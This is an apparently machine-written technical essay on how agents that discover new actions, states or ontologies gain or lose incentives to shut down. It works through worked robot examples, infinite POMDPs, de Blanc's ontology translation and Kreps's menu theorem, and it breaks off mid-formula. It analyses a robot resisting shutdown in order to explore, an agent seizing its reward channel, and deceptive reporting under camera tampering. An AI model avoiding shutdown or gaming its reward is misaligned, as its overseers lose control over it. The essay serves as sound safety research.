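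Their method relies on similarity. They assume that every possible action, present or future, corresponds to a point in a space that the agent can't see, and that nearby points have similar effects. From this they derive a limit on how much the agent loses by not having all the actions:

loss ≤ γ ρ ε R / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest reward, γ the discount factor, ρ a measure of how quickly effects change from one point to the next, and ε a measure of how thinly the available actions cover the space. If new actions keep arriving from all over the space, ε shrinks and the loss goes to zero. The upper limit on the loss is loose for small sets of actions. With γ at 0.9 it is 90ρεR, but the best and worst possible discounted total rewards differ by only 20R, so the limit is informative only if ρε is below about 0.22.

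The algorithm, LAICA, splits the policy into two parts. The first picks a point in an estimate of the hidden space, and the second maps that point to an available action. When new actions arrive, LAICA first retrains only the second part to predict which action caused each observed change of state. This requires no rewards and relatively little data. LAICA then improves the first part.

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze with 256 moves and on two recommendation tasks built from real click data, one with 1,498 video tutorials and one with 1,843 software tools. In each case the agent started with a fifth of the actions and received the rest in four batches. The better version of LAICA did almost twice as well as both an agent that started over after each batch and one that added the new actions to its old policy. Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work when new actions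 have nothing in common with the old ones, as with an entirely new category of product, and such actions come closest to open-world novelty.

In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) let actions disappear as well as appear, as when a robot hand loses a finger. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) give each new action a starting value of zero and make the agent explore at random again. In a small grid world, they added a jump action 300 episodes into training. Their agent found a shorter route that used the jump, while a standard learner kept to its old path.

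How a robot explores affects whether it shuts down. In an MDPU, exploring is a separate action that the robot can take only while it is running, so wanting to explore gives it a reason to stay on. The kind of agent that de la Rosa and colleagues describe instead explores by picking among its actions at random. If the robot did this when job D appeared, choosing among shutdown and jobs A, B, C and D, it would have a 1 in 5 chance of shutting down.

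LAICA gives the robot no reason to stay on for the sake of future actions either, because it maximizes reward with the actions available now and doesn't plan for the next batch. A growing list of actions therefore gives an agent an incentive to keep running only if the agent expects the list to grow and the additions to be worth having.

### The robot and the job it has not found

The MDPU can be used to calculate how strong such an incentive is. The simplified version below discounts future rewards, so delay makes them worth less. Halpern and colleagues instead use the long-run average reward, which time spent exploring does not ultimately reduce.

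Suppose the robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. It knows four permanent options, shutdown and jobs A, B and C. If we ignore the extra step it takes to reach a job, each option pays a fixed amount per step from the moment the robot chooses it. The robot can also explore. Each attempt pays nothing but has a 0.1 chance of revealing job D, which pays 10 per step. The robot knows these figures and is certain that job D exists.

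A payment of 10 a step forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. If *V* is the value of exploring until job D turns up, then

*V* = 0.9 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × *V*),

which gives *V* = 9/0.19, or about 47.4. That equals a steady payment of about 4.7 a step. So the robot should explore if its best known option pays less than about 4.7, and otherwise take that option.

If the reward for shutting down is 4 and the rewards for the jobs are 3, 2 and 1, a robot that has never considered further jobs shuts down immediately, while a robot that expects to find job D keeps running. If the reward for shutting down is 5, both robots shut down, even though the reward for job D would be twice as large.

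The next table shows how the threshold depends on the two assumptions. Each entry is the steady reward per step at which exploring stops being worthwhile.

| Chance of discovery per attempt | Job D pays 5 | Job D pays 10 | Job D pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 47.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 81.8 |

The threshold also rises with the agent's patience. With a discount factor of 0.99, the middle entry rises from 4.7 to 9.1. As the factor approaches 1, the threshold approaches the full payment of job D for any constant chance above zero.

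These assumptions can matter more than the count of reward assignments. There are 24 ways to assign payments of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four known options. Without exploration, the robot keeps running in 18 of them. If exploring is worth 4.7, it keeps running in all 24, because the best known option always pays 4. With the same number of jobs but a discovery chance of 0.01, exploring is worth only 0.8, and the robot again keeps running in 18.

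The incentive to explore can also disappear over time. Suppose the discovery chance is 1/(*t* + 1)², as in the example by Halpern and colleagues, and shutdown again gives a reward of 4. The first two attempts are worth making, but the third, with a chance of 1/16, is not. The robot explores twice and then shuts down if it has found nothing, which has a probability of 2/3.

Doubt has a similar effect. Suppose the robot gives job D a 50% chance of existing. If the job exists, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. Shutting down gives a reward of 2. Each failure lowers the robot's confidence, and after ten it puts the chance that job D exists at about 26%. Another attempt is then no longer worthwhile, so it shuts down. The incentive to keep running comes from what the robot believes it could find, whether or not anything is there, so a robot that is certain of job D never reaches this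 point. If there is no such job, it explores forever and gets no reward.

Other assumptions about the payoff remove the incentive altogether. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the reverse case, in which the agent knows all its actions but not all the states. When the agent reaches a new state, it initially assigns that state the average value of the known ones. They also assume a "homeland condition", which holds that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than that average. Their agent then learns nearly as efficiently as one that knew all the states from the start.

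If the same condition applied to the robot's options, and these had rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the reward for job D would probably be no more than 2.5. The robot would have no reason to look for it and would shut down. However, Zhu and colleagues can't include the shutdown itself in their model, because they assume the agent has some chance of getting from any state to any other in a single step.

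The main question is where the chance of discovery and the payoff come from. In an MDPU, the analyst still has the full list, including job D, and can check whether the robot's expectations are right.

Nobody can make that check if no one has thought of job D. The robot may still act on a guess, as in economic models of awareness of unawareness such as the one in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), where an agent puts a subjective value on learning something it cannot foresee. But the formula's result, whether to keep running or shut down, would then depend on guesses about both the chance of discovery and the payoff. With a discovery chance of 0.1 and a shutdown payoff of 4, the robot would keep running if it guessed that the unknown job's payoff was 10, and shut down if it guessed 5.

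## The infinite POMDP: a model that adds states as evidence requires

A robot needs some basis for estimating how likely it is to find an unknown job and how much reward that job would bring. Bayesian statistics offers one, a probability distribution over models with an unlimited number of states. *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Doshi-Velez, 2009) builds a reinforcement learner on such a distribution. The learner starts with a few states and adds more when its experience is hard to explain without them. Its predictions about states it has never visited come from the distribution, which the designer chooses.

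### Acting without seeing the state

An agent in an ordinary MDP can see which state it is in, but many real agents can't. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the example of a machine or bridge whose condition only an inspection can reveal, and even an inspection may miss some flaws.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations to an MDP, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each step. For each state, it multiplies the probability that its last action led there by the probability of the latest observation in that state. It then rescales the results to sum to 1.

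Doshi-Velez's main example is a game called tiger-3. One of three doors hides a reward of 10, and each of the other two hides a tiger, which gives a reward of −100. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the right door 85% of the time. Suppose each door is equally likely at first and the errors split evenly between the two wrong doors. After hearing "door 1" once, the agent is 85% sure of door 1, but the expected reward for opening it is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent hears "door 1" again, it is 98.5% sure, and the expected reward rises to about 8.3.

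This calculation starts from a list of three states. Earlier Bayesian learners could estimate the probabilities in a POMDP from experience, but someone had to specify the number of states.

### How often something new appears

The Chinese restaurant process is a simple rule for how a list grows. Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, describe it as a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a fixed number *a*. After *n* customers,

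chance of a new table = *a*/(*n* + *a*).

With *a* = 1 and *n* = 9, the chance of a new table is 0.1. The tables stand for categories, such as kinds of job, and the customers stand for observations. New categories become rarer but never stop appearing. With *a* = 1, the expected number of categories is 2.9 after 10 observations, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. With *a* = 5, it is 15.7 after 100. The formula serves the same purpose as the discovery probability in the model by Halpern and colleagues, and the modeler chooses *a*.

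As customers keep arriving, each table's share of them approaches a fixed value. The Dirichlet process is a distribution over these shares and over what each table stands for. One way to generate the shares is to break a stick of length 1. The first table gets a random fraction of the stick, and each later table gets a random fraction of what is left. With *a* = 1, the average shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

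A POMDP needs more than one such distribution, because each combination of state and action has its own probabilities for the next state. If every combination drew its own list of states from a continuous range, no two lists would share a state, so a robot leaving its charging station and a robot leaving the workshop could never arrive in the same corridor. The hierarchical Dirichlet process of Teh and colleagues solves this with two levels. The top level draws one list of states with an overall popularity for each, and every combination of state and action then draws its own probabilities over that shared list. *Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2014) explains that the top level encourages the model to reuse states. This gives the infinite hidden Markov model, which describes sequences that an observer watches but does not influence. Doshi-Velez added actions and rewards to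 it.

The two levels make new states rarer. If the agent has taken an action in some state *n* times, the average chance that the next attempt leads somewhere new is

*αr*/(*n* + *α*),

where *r* is the overall popularity of all unvisited states together, and *α* determines how closely each combination follows the overall popularities. With *α* = 1, *n* = 9 and *r* = 0.2, the chance is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

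A world can have infinitely many states and still not be open. Adler and Subramanian (2023), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, study systems such as communication networks, where the state records the lengths of queues that can grow without limit. The modeler can describe all of these states in advance, whereas in the infinite POMDP a state has no description until the agent's experience provides one.

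### How the agent learns and plans

The agent can't compute its belief over all infinite models exactly, so it works with a small sample of them.

1. It draws ten models that could plausibly have produced its history of actions, observations and rewards. To keep each draw finite, it picks a random cutoff for every step of the history and ignores transitions less probable than the cutoff.
2. After each new step, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the step well. From time to time, it draws a fresh set.
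3. It plans by looking ahead, typically three actions deep, and averages the results over its models.
4. It takes an action and adds the outcome to its history.

The sampling step determines how many states there are. The distribution favors states that are already visited often, so a model with an additional state must explain the history better to be as probable as one without it.

Tiger-3 shows how quickly evidence can add a state. Suppose the agent has found the reward only behind doors 1 and 2, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the current round started in a new state. In either old state, it would hear "door 3" only 7.5% of the time. The agent doesn't know what it would hear in a new state, so it starts by treating all three answers as equally likely and updates those probabilities as it listens. Hearing "door 3" once raises the probability of a new state to 4%. After two, three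 and four such answers, it is 23%, 71% and 96%. An agent that started from 0.1% would reach 95% after five answers, so making the starting probability ten times smaller adds only about one more listen.

Planning must also account for unvisited states. *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues, 2015) combines them all into one state. The probability of reaching it is whatever the visited states leave over, and its reward is the average reward under the prior, the distribution the agent started with. The paper calls this a heuristic, since a full calculation would consider every possible unvisited state separately.

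### The third door and other experiments

In the 2015 version of the tiger-3 experiment, the reward was behind door 1 or door 2, with equal probability, for the first 750 interactions. The agent's results improved steadily, and it learned never to open door 3. After that, the reward could be behind any of the three doors. Performance dipped and recovered, and the number of states in the agent's models grew. The 2009 version kept the reward away from door 3 for 100 rounds and later put it there 20% of the time. Performance dipped and recovered in a similar way.

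The agent could learn about door 3 without opening it because listening provided evidence, but the NovGrid learner that avoided lava had no such evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that the true model stays the same, so the agent treats the reward behind door 3 as a part of the world it had not visited before. It therefore has no reason to discard its earlier experience, but it can't conclude that an old rule no longer applies.

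Two corridor tasks show when the agent leaves states out. In the first, a corridor six steps long, only the two ends looked different. The agent at first treated the whole middle as one state, and later inferred six states from the number of steps it needed. The second corridor had loops with identical upper and lower branches. The agent never gave the branches separate states but still learned to act optimally.

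Doshi-Velez also tested the agent on five standard problems, with 200 rounds of learning and 100 of testing. The table compares the agent with a learner that used the same sampling method but knew the true number of states.

| Problem | True states | Inferred states | Reward, number of states known | Reward, infinite POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (two doors) | 2 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 4.06 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
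| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 7,267 | 6,508 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −51 | −13 |
| Dialog | 51 | 2 | −1,326 | −1,009 |

In four of the five problems, the infinite POMDP did at least as well without being told the number of states. Overestimating that number worked poorly. On the gridworld, a learner with ten times the true number of states took 59 times as long to train as the infinite POMDP and scored −67. On the dialog problem, it had not finished training after several days.

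The 2015 paper extended the comparison to 12 problems with between 2 and 896 states. The infinite POMDP again matched the learner that knew the number of states, but every method struggled with the largest problems. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing actions, some of which rewarded exploration explicitly, and found little difference. They suspect that an agent learns enough about these problems simply by acting. In other worlds, such an agent could miss a job hidden behind a door that it has no reason to open.

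The model infers states to help it predict, so counting them would not tell an analyst how many outcomes the world has. Suppose jobs A, B and C look alike to the robot and give the same reward. Its model may then have only two end states, one for all three jobs and one for shutdown, while the analyst's list has four. More data won't necessarily fix this. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs with different transitions between their hidden states. Both produce the same observations with the same probabilities under every sequence of actions, so no learner can tell them apart just by acting and observing.

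### Newer models that grow

Recent work has greatly sped up growing models and applied them to images. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that learns simple video games from the screen. The agent models what it sees with separate sets of components for objects, object types, ways of moving and interactions. For each new observation, it finds the component that explains it best. If that component's fit is worse than *a* times the fit expected from an empty new component, the agent adds a component. This is a version of the restaurant rule without the randomness. Every 500 frames, the agent looks for interaction components it can merge.

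Experimenters compared AXIOM with two strong deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM's average score was the highest in six games, tied for highest in two and the lowest in the other two. In Hunt, it scored 206, while the others scored 4 and 6. When the experimenters changed the colors of the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM added new object types and had to relearn how they moved, so its performance dropped slightly before recovering. The objects behaved as before, so an analyst counting AXIOM's object types would have seen an increase that reflected no new possibility in the game and had no bearing on incentives.

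AXIOM also has a fixed maximum number of components, and such limits are common. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) gives its agent a set of empty slots for new patterns, which limits how complex the model can become. Such an agent can learn to recognize new situations until the slots are full, after which it has to fit anything new into an existing category.

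Other systems add variables instead of states. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's internal description of the world gain dimensions whenever the agent moves to a new task. The agent tries varied behaviors to learn what matters, and a filter then keeps the parts of the description that help predict reward. In a simulated block-stacking task, the description captured the positions and orientations of the blocks and the gripper, but not the blocks' size. The policy receives only what passes the filter, so a robot with such a filter could detect door D and still ignore it if the door made no difference to the reward in its current task.

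*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) is closer to the infinite POMDP in that it keeps a weighted set of models and adjusts the weights as data come in. A language model proposes new structures for the set, including their hidden variables, and can take into account where the existing models fail. Its proposals can therefore draw on general knowledge about what kinds of things exist, which a Dirichlet process lacks. *Before We Adapt* (2026), by contrast, studies agents that face one changed environment after another, but defines them all over a single global set of states, actions and observations.

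### What the infinite list leaves fixed

Doshi-Velez's agent needs a complete list of actions, observations and possible reward values before it starts, so only its set of hidden states can grow. In tiger-3, the agent could already open door 3 and hear "door 3" before the new state appeared, so that state combined familiar elements in a new way.

Suppose door D opens in the workshop, but the robot's camera software can report only "door A", "door B", "door C" or "no door", and reports door D as door A. HYDRA would raise its estimate for job A. An infinite POMDP can do better by inferring two hidden states that both look like door A but give different rewards, so the model can represent job D separately from job A. This works only if job D's reward is among the listed values. If the robot needs a new action to get through door D, such as turning a handle, adding states won't help. The explore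 action in an MDPU is meant for that case.

### Two priors and the robot's choice

Reward assignments cannot be counted when the list of jobs is endless, but the infinite POMDP still produces a decision because its prior assigns a probability to reaching unseen states and an expected reward to those states. For the robot, every unseen job has the same expected reward.

Suppose shutdown again pays 4 per step and jobs A, B and C pay 3, 2 and 1. There is also an unmarked door, and the robot is certain that it leads to a job it has never seen. If it enters, it has to stay. Consider two priors for the reward of an unseen job:

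- If every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the average is 5, and the robot goes through the door.
- If every whole number from 0 to 4 is equally likely, the average is 2, and the robot shuts down.

The workshop, the known rewards and the robot's experience are the same in both cases, so the difference in how much the robot favors unseen jobs comes from a modeling choice, which can be accidental. Doshi-Velez and colleagues used a prior in their experiments that treated all listed reward values alike, so an unseen state's expected reward was the average of the list. In tiger-3, the average of the two door rewards, −100 and 10, is −45. The agent therefore expected unseen states to be very bad, although nobody had intended to make it cautious.

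The robot's experience could help it choose between the priors. Jobs that pay 3, 2 and 1 are about 11 times as likely under the second prior as under the first. After seeing them, a robot that began with equal confidence in both priors would expect an unseen job to pay about 2.3, and would shut down. Doshi-Velez and colleagues kept the settings of their priors fixed, so their agent does not learn this way. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) includes a task in which known places provide information about unknown ones. An agent explores an infinite grid where every row and column has its own hidden tendency to contain rewards. The designer still sets the starting chance that an unseen cell contains a reward, which is 22% in the experiment. After the agent finds one reward, the chance rises to 33% for another cell in the same column, in a row it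 hasn't explored.

The probability that the prior gives to new states also matters. Suppose the robot must walk to find an unseen job. Each walk takes one unpaid step and shows it one door, and its first three walks showed it doors A, B and C. It expects an unseen job to pay 5 and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Another walk is worthwhile only if the chance of a new job is at least 4/9. Under the Chinese restaurant process, that chance is 1/4 if *a* = 1 and 4/7 if *a* = 4. The robot shuts down in the first case and keeps walking in the second, even though it expects the same reward from an unseen job in both.

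The catch-all state also hides the value of being able to look before choosing. Suppose one unseen job in five yields a reward of 10 per step and the rest yield nothing, for an average of 2. A robot that has to stay in whatever job it finds should shut down instead, for a reward of 4 per step. But if it can look behind the unmarked door and still shut down afterwards, its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 per step, which is worth the one-step delay. A planner given only the average would shut down at once. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their catch-all state ignores such variation.

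Some planners have a reason to continue that does not depend on expected reward. AXIOM chooses plans partly by how much it would learn about its world from them. A robot that has shut down learns nothing more, so this bonus for learning would favor the unmarked door even under the second prior, and a large enough bonus would outweigh the reward for shutdown. The bonus can also lower the score. In the game Cross, AXIOM averaged −68 with it and −7 without it.

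All of these examples assume that the robot knows what shutdown is. An infinite POMDP could not learn this by trying the off switch, and neither could the robot with unlabeled buttons. On average, the model predicts that an untried action leads to each state in proportion to that state's overall popularity, which mostly favors places the robot already visits often. The off switch would therefore look like an ordinary button that leads somewhere familiar. Shaw and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that random exploration can always reach every state. They note that an agent trapped in one part of a system learns only how that part works. An agent can have an incentive to seek or avoid permanent shutdown only if someone puts shutdown into its prior or gives it another source of information about it.

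## De Blanc's corridor: what becomes of a goal when the states change

An agent using an infinite POMDP learns the value of a new state from the rewards it observes there, and relies on a prior until it has observed any. A designer can also write the goal directly into the agent's model by assigning a number to each state. If the agent then replaces that model with a better one, the new states have no numbers. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states or objects the agent uses to describe the world.

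In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its first model is classical physics, so its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so it can no longer work out how good a state is.

Such an agent may keep acting. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system whose goal is to produce diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the system adopts a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms there and so value every outcome in that model equally. Its choices then depend on the tiny probability it still assigns to carbon atoms being fundamental.

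The robot would do the same. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of a new model in which no end state has a value, and gives the old model the remaining 0.1%. The new model adds the same amount to every option, so the robot still picks whatever the old model ranks highest.

### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc leaves the original numbers alone and translates the states. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

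U′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*), summed over all old states *o*.

If a new state counts as 70% job A, worth 3, and 30% job B, worth 2, its utility is 2.7.

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, meaning how actions change the states and what the sensors show in each. The names of the states should make no difference. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.) He then fits both maps together:

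1. Translate a new state into the old model with φ, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back with ψ. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to predict for the old one.
3. Compare what the sensors should show in each state with what they should show in its translation.
4. Add up the mismatches over all states and actions, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

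The idea comes from bisimulation, a computer-science test of whether two systems can simulate each other. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*i*) × ln(P(*i*)/Q(*i*)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a 50% chance, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the approximation gives it no chance, the divergence is infinite.

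With T for the table of an action's effects, A for the table of sensor readings, and subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the total is

Σ D(T₁‖ψT₀φ) + Σ D(T₀‖φT₁ψ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ),

where the sums run over all actions. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. Its text describes the version above.)

### Four places become five

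De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other place. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places.

The program that fits the maps starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the fit. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better pair of maps exists. De Blanc's program found several local optima. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column gives the chance that translating a new place into the old model and back returns the same place.

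| New place | Old place it maps to | Utility | Returns to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 72% |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 100% |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, which agrees with common sense. If the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

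De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, which overstates the fit at the middle place. A step right from there leads to place 4, but the translated prediction gives place 4 only a 36% chance and the right end 50%, because the old corridor is shorter. The divergence for that step is 1.02. This doesn't affect the goal, which depends only on the right end, where the fit is exact.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and sensor readings, so it can't deal with a robot that gains a new arm or encounters a new kind of door handle. He leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others.

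### A ceiling on the value of new states

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so under de Blanc's averaging no new state can be worth more than the best old one. De Blanc does not discuss this consequence.

Suppose shutdown is worth 4 and jobs A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1. The robot's new model also contains job D, which it can reach with actions it already has. If job D resembles A and B equally, the robot values it at 2.5, even if the robot's owners would have valued it at 10. The robot therefore has no reason to seek job D for its own sake. In the MDPU example, by contrast, the robot put off shutdown because it expected job D to be worth 10.

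This also changes the share of reward assignments in which continuing is best. There are 24 ways to give the four old end states the values 1 to 4. If the map carries each assignment over unchanged, job D can at most tie with the best old end state. Continuing is therefore still best in 18 of the 24 assignments, or 3 in 4, whereas it would be best in 4 in 5 if job D had a value of its own. The share also stays at 3 in 4 if the new model distinguishes five storage bays for a robot that is off, because the map sends all five to the old shutdown state. The share now depends on how the designers divided the world in the first model, rather than on how finely the new model divides it.

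The translated values also have a floor. If the worst old state is worth 1, a new state in which the workshop burns down is worth at least 1, so a robot with a translated goal can't treat a new disaster as worse than everything on its original list.

A new state with no reward of its own can still change the robot's decision by shortening the route to a rewarded state. Suppose job A gives a reward of 4 per step but is three unrewarded steps away, shutdown gives 3 per step immediately, and the robot discounts by 0.9 per step. Shutdown is worth 30 and job A is worth 0.9³ × 40, or about 29, so the robot shuts down. If its new model includes a passage that brings job A within one step, the job is worth 36 and the robot chooses it instead.

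### What structure leaves open

The corridor is an easy case. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to new situations, places such problems on a scale from a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what to do. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many different problems that need different methods. One large group, which includes the corridor, concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world.

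Even the corridor has two defensible answers. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same place, but in the new model the first is place 5 and the second is place 4. De Blanc concedes that place 4 might be right, though he finds it a stretch. It would be right if the designers had chosen that spot because it had a power socket. The method picks place 5 because the sensors can recognize an end, regardless of why the designers wanted the agent there.

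Sometimes the models' structure doesn't determine which map between them is correct. Suppose a robot must keep a lamp in a sealed room switched off. It has a button that toggles the lamp, but it can't see the result. Its new model replaces "on" and "off" with "current flowing" and "no current". Matching "current flowing" with "on" and matching it with "off" both fit perfectly, because each press of the button reverses the state in both models and the sensors show nothing in either. The second match reverses the goal, so the robot would try to keep the lamp on. Which match the program finds would depend on its random starting values. A record of the lamp's initial state could show which is correct, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't use one.

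Such exact ties are probably rare in rich environments. A more serious objection is that a new model can draw distinctions that ought to matter to the goal, and even a unique best map that fits perfectly doesn't show whether they do. *ontology identification*, an essay on the diamond example, raises the case of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone has to decide whether it counts. The essay compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people and lack others. Knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain would not settle that question.

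Suppose the robot's new model divides job A into packing medicine and packing stolen goods, which look and feel the same to the robot. The map gives both a value of 3. Treating the two as equal is a judgment about value, and a bad one in this case, although one could defend it as a sensible default because the designers never asked for a distinction.

If translation requires such judgments, the translator must get the information for them from somewhere. *implications of automated ontology identification*, an online discussion, contains a version of this puzzle. Suppose a program could learn to translate from a limited set of answers to purely factual questions, and that translating correctly requires an understanding of human values. It is unclear where the program would have learned those values.

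### Percepts, features and questions

De Blanc mentions that defining the goal on percepts, the agent's raw inputs, avoids the crisis because percepts stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has such a goal. It maximizes the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for it. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind to behave as intended only until it can seize control of the channel. For example, an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can put pictures in front of its camera.

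A goal defined over percepts also needs a rule for scoring their absence, since a robot that has shut down receives none. If missing input scores zero and every job gives a positive reward, the robot will avoid shutdown because of a convention its designers may never have considered.

Another option is to define the goal in terms of features the agent can recognize in any model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a model and then searches it for whatever fits the description. In a small worked case, an agent with such a goal has no reason to tamper with its own observations. But the learned model may contain nothing that fits the description, so defining a goal this way assumes something about what the world contains.

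Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat a goal as a sum over features, each with a strength and a value, which removes the ceiling on what a new job can be worth. If the robot's goal is worth 1 per box packed and job D packs 10 boxes per step, job D is worth 10, and a robot whose shutdown is worth 4 has a reason to look for job D. Whether new jobs give the robot an incentive to keep running depends on how its designers carry the goal over to the new model.

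Someone still has to supply the values of the features, and feedback may not determine them. Suppose people have rated only jobs A, B and C, where every box packed makes one unit of noise. Their ratings fit a value of 1 per box and 0 per unit of noise, but they fit 0 per box and 1 per unit of noise equally well. A silent job D with 10 boxes could therefore be worth 10 or 0. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur can be produced by adding and scaling the combinations people believe they have seen.

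Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to survive a change of model. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, such as the states of two distant parts of a gas. In each model, hidden variables must account for any connection between the parts. A concept from the first model can be computed from the second model's hidden variables, whatever they are, if and only if each part of the gas is enough on its own to determine it. The "only if" holds because the second model might use a full description of either part as its hidden variable.

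The temperature of a gas in equilibrium passes this test, because a thermometer in either part gives the same reading. De Blanc's first example therefore has a solution if the designers define the goal by temperature instead of by atoms. The corridor is harder because crossing it takes a different number of steps in each model, and the theorem covers only observations that are the same in both.

The agent could also ask people, but *ontology identification* points out that its definition of its programmers may itself depend on the old model. An agent that defines them as arrangements of carbon atoms might not find them in a model made of quantum fields. People also have limited patience. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether happy-looking human shapes need brains long after the programmers have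 lost interest.

Answers from people may not identify the right translation either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. They want to train a second program to answer questions about what the AI knows. That program might translate the AI's model into human concepts, or it might work out what a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds of program give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't separate them. They differ when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when the answer matters most. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favor the translator, such as penalizing complexity or inconsistent answers, and find a possible failure for each, though they don't consider their case against consistency checks conclusive.

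Being able to ask its owners can also delay the robot's shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 4 per step, and the robot thinks there is a 20% chance its owners will value job D at 10 and an 80% chance they will value it at nothing. As with the unmarked door, the robot does better to stay on for one step without reward to find out, provided it can still shut down afterwards. With de Blanc's map, job D could not be worth more than 4, so the robot would shut down without asking.

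## Valuing options and surprises that cannot be described

De Blanc's method gives a new state a value only once the agent has a model that contains it. But an agent often has to choose before then, knowing only that something it hasn't thought of may turn up. Economists have long studied this problem because people sign contracts and write constitutions without being able to list everything that might happen.

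### Preferring the longer menu

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices in which a person first picks a set of options and later picks one option from it. Suppose a diner must choose today which menu she will order from in several months. If she knows she will want fish, she gains nothing from a menu that also offers steak. So if she prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

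Kreps makes three assumptions about how a person ranks menus:

- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent with one another.
- A menu is at least as good as any shorter menu it contains.
- If adding certain dishes to a menu brings her no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either.

Kreps proved that anyone who ranks menus in this way acts as if she used the formula

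V(*x*) = Σ max U(*b*, *s*),

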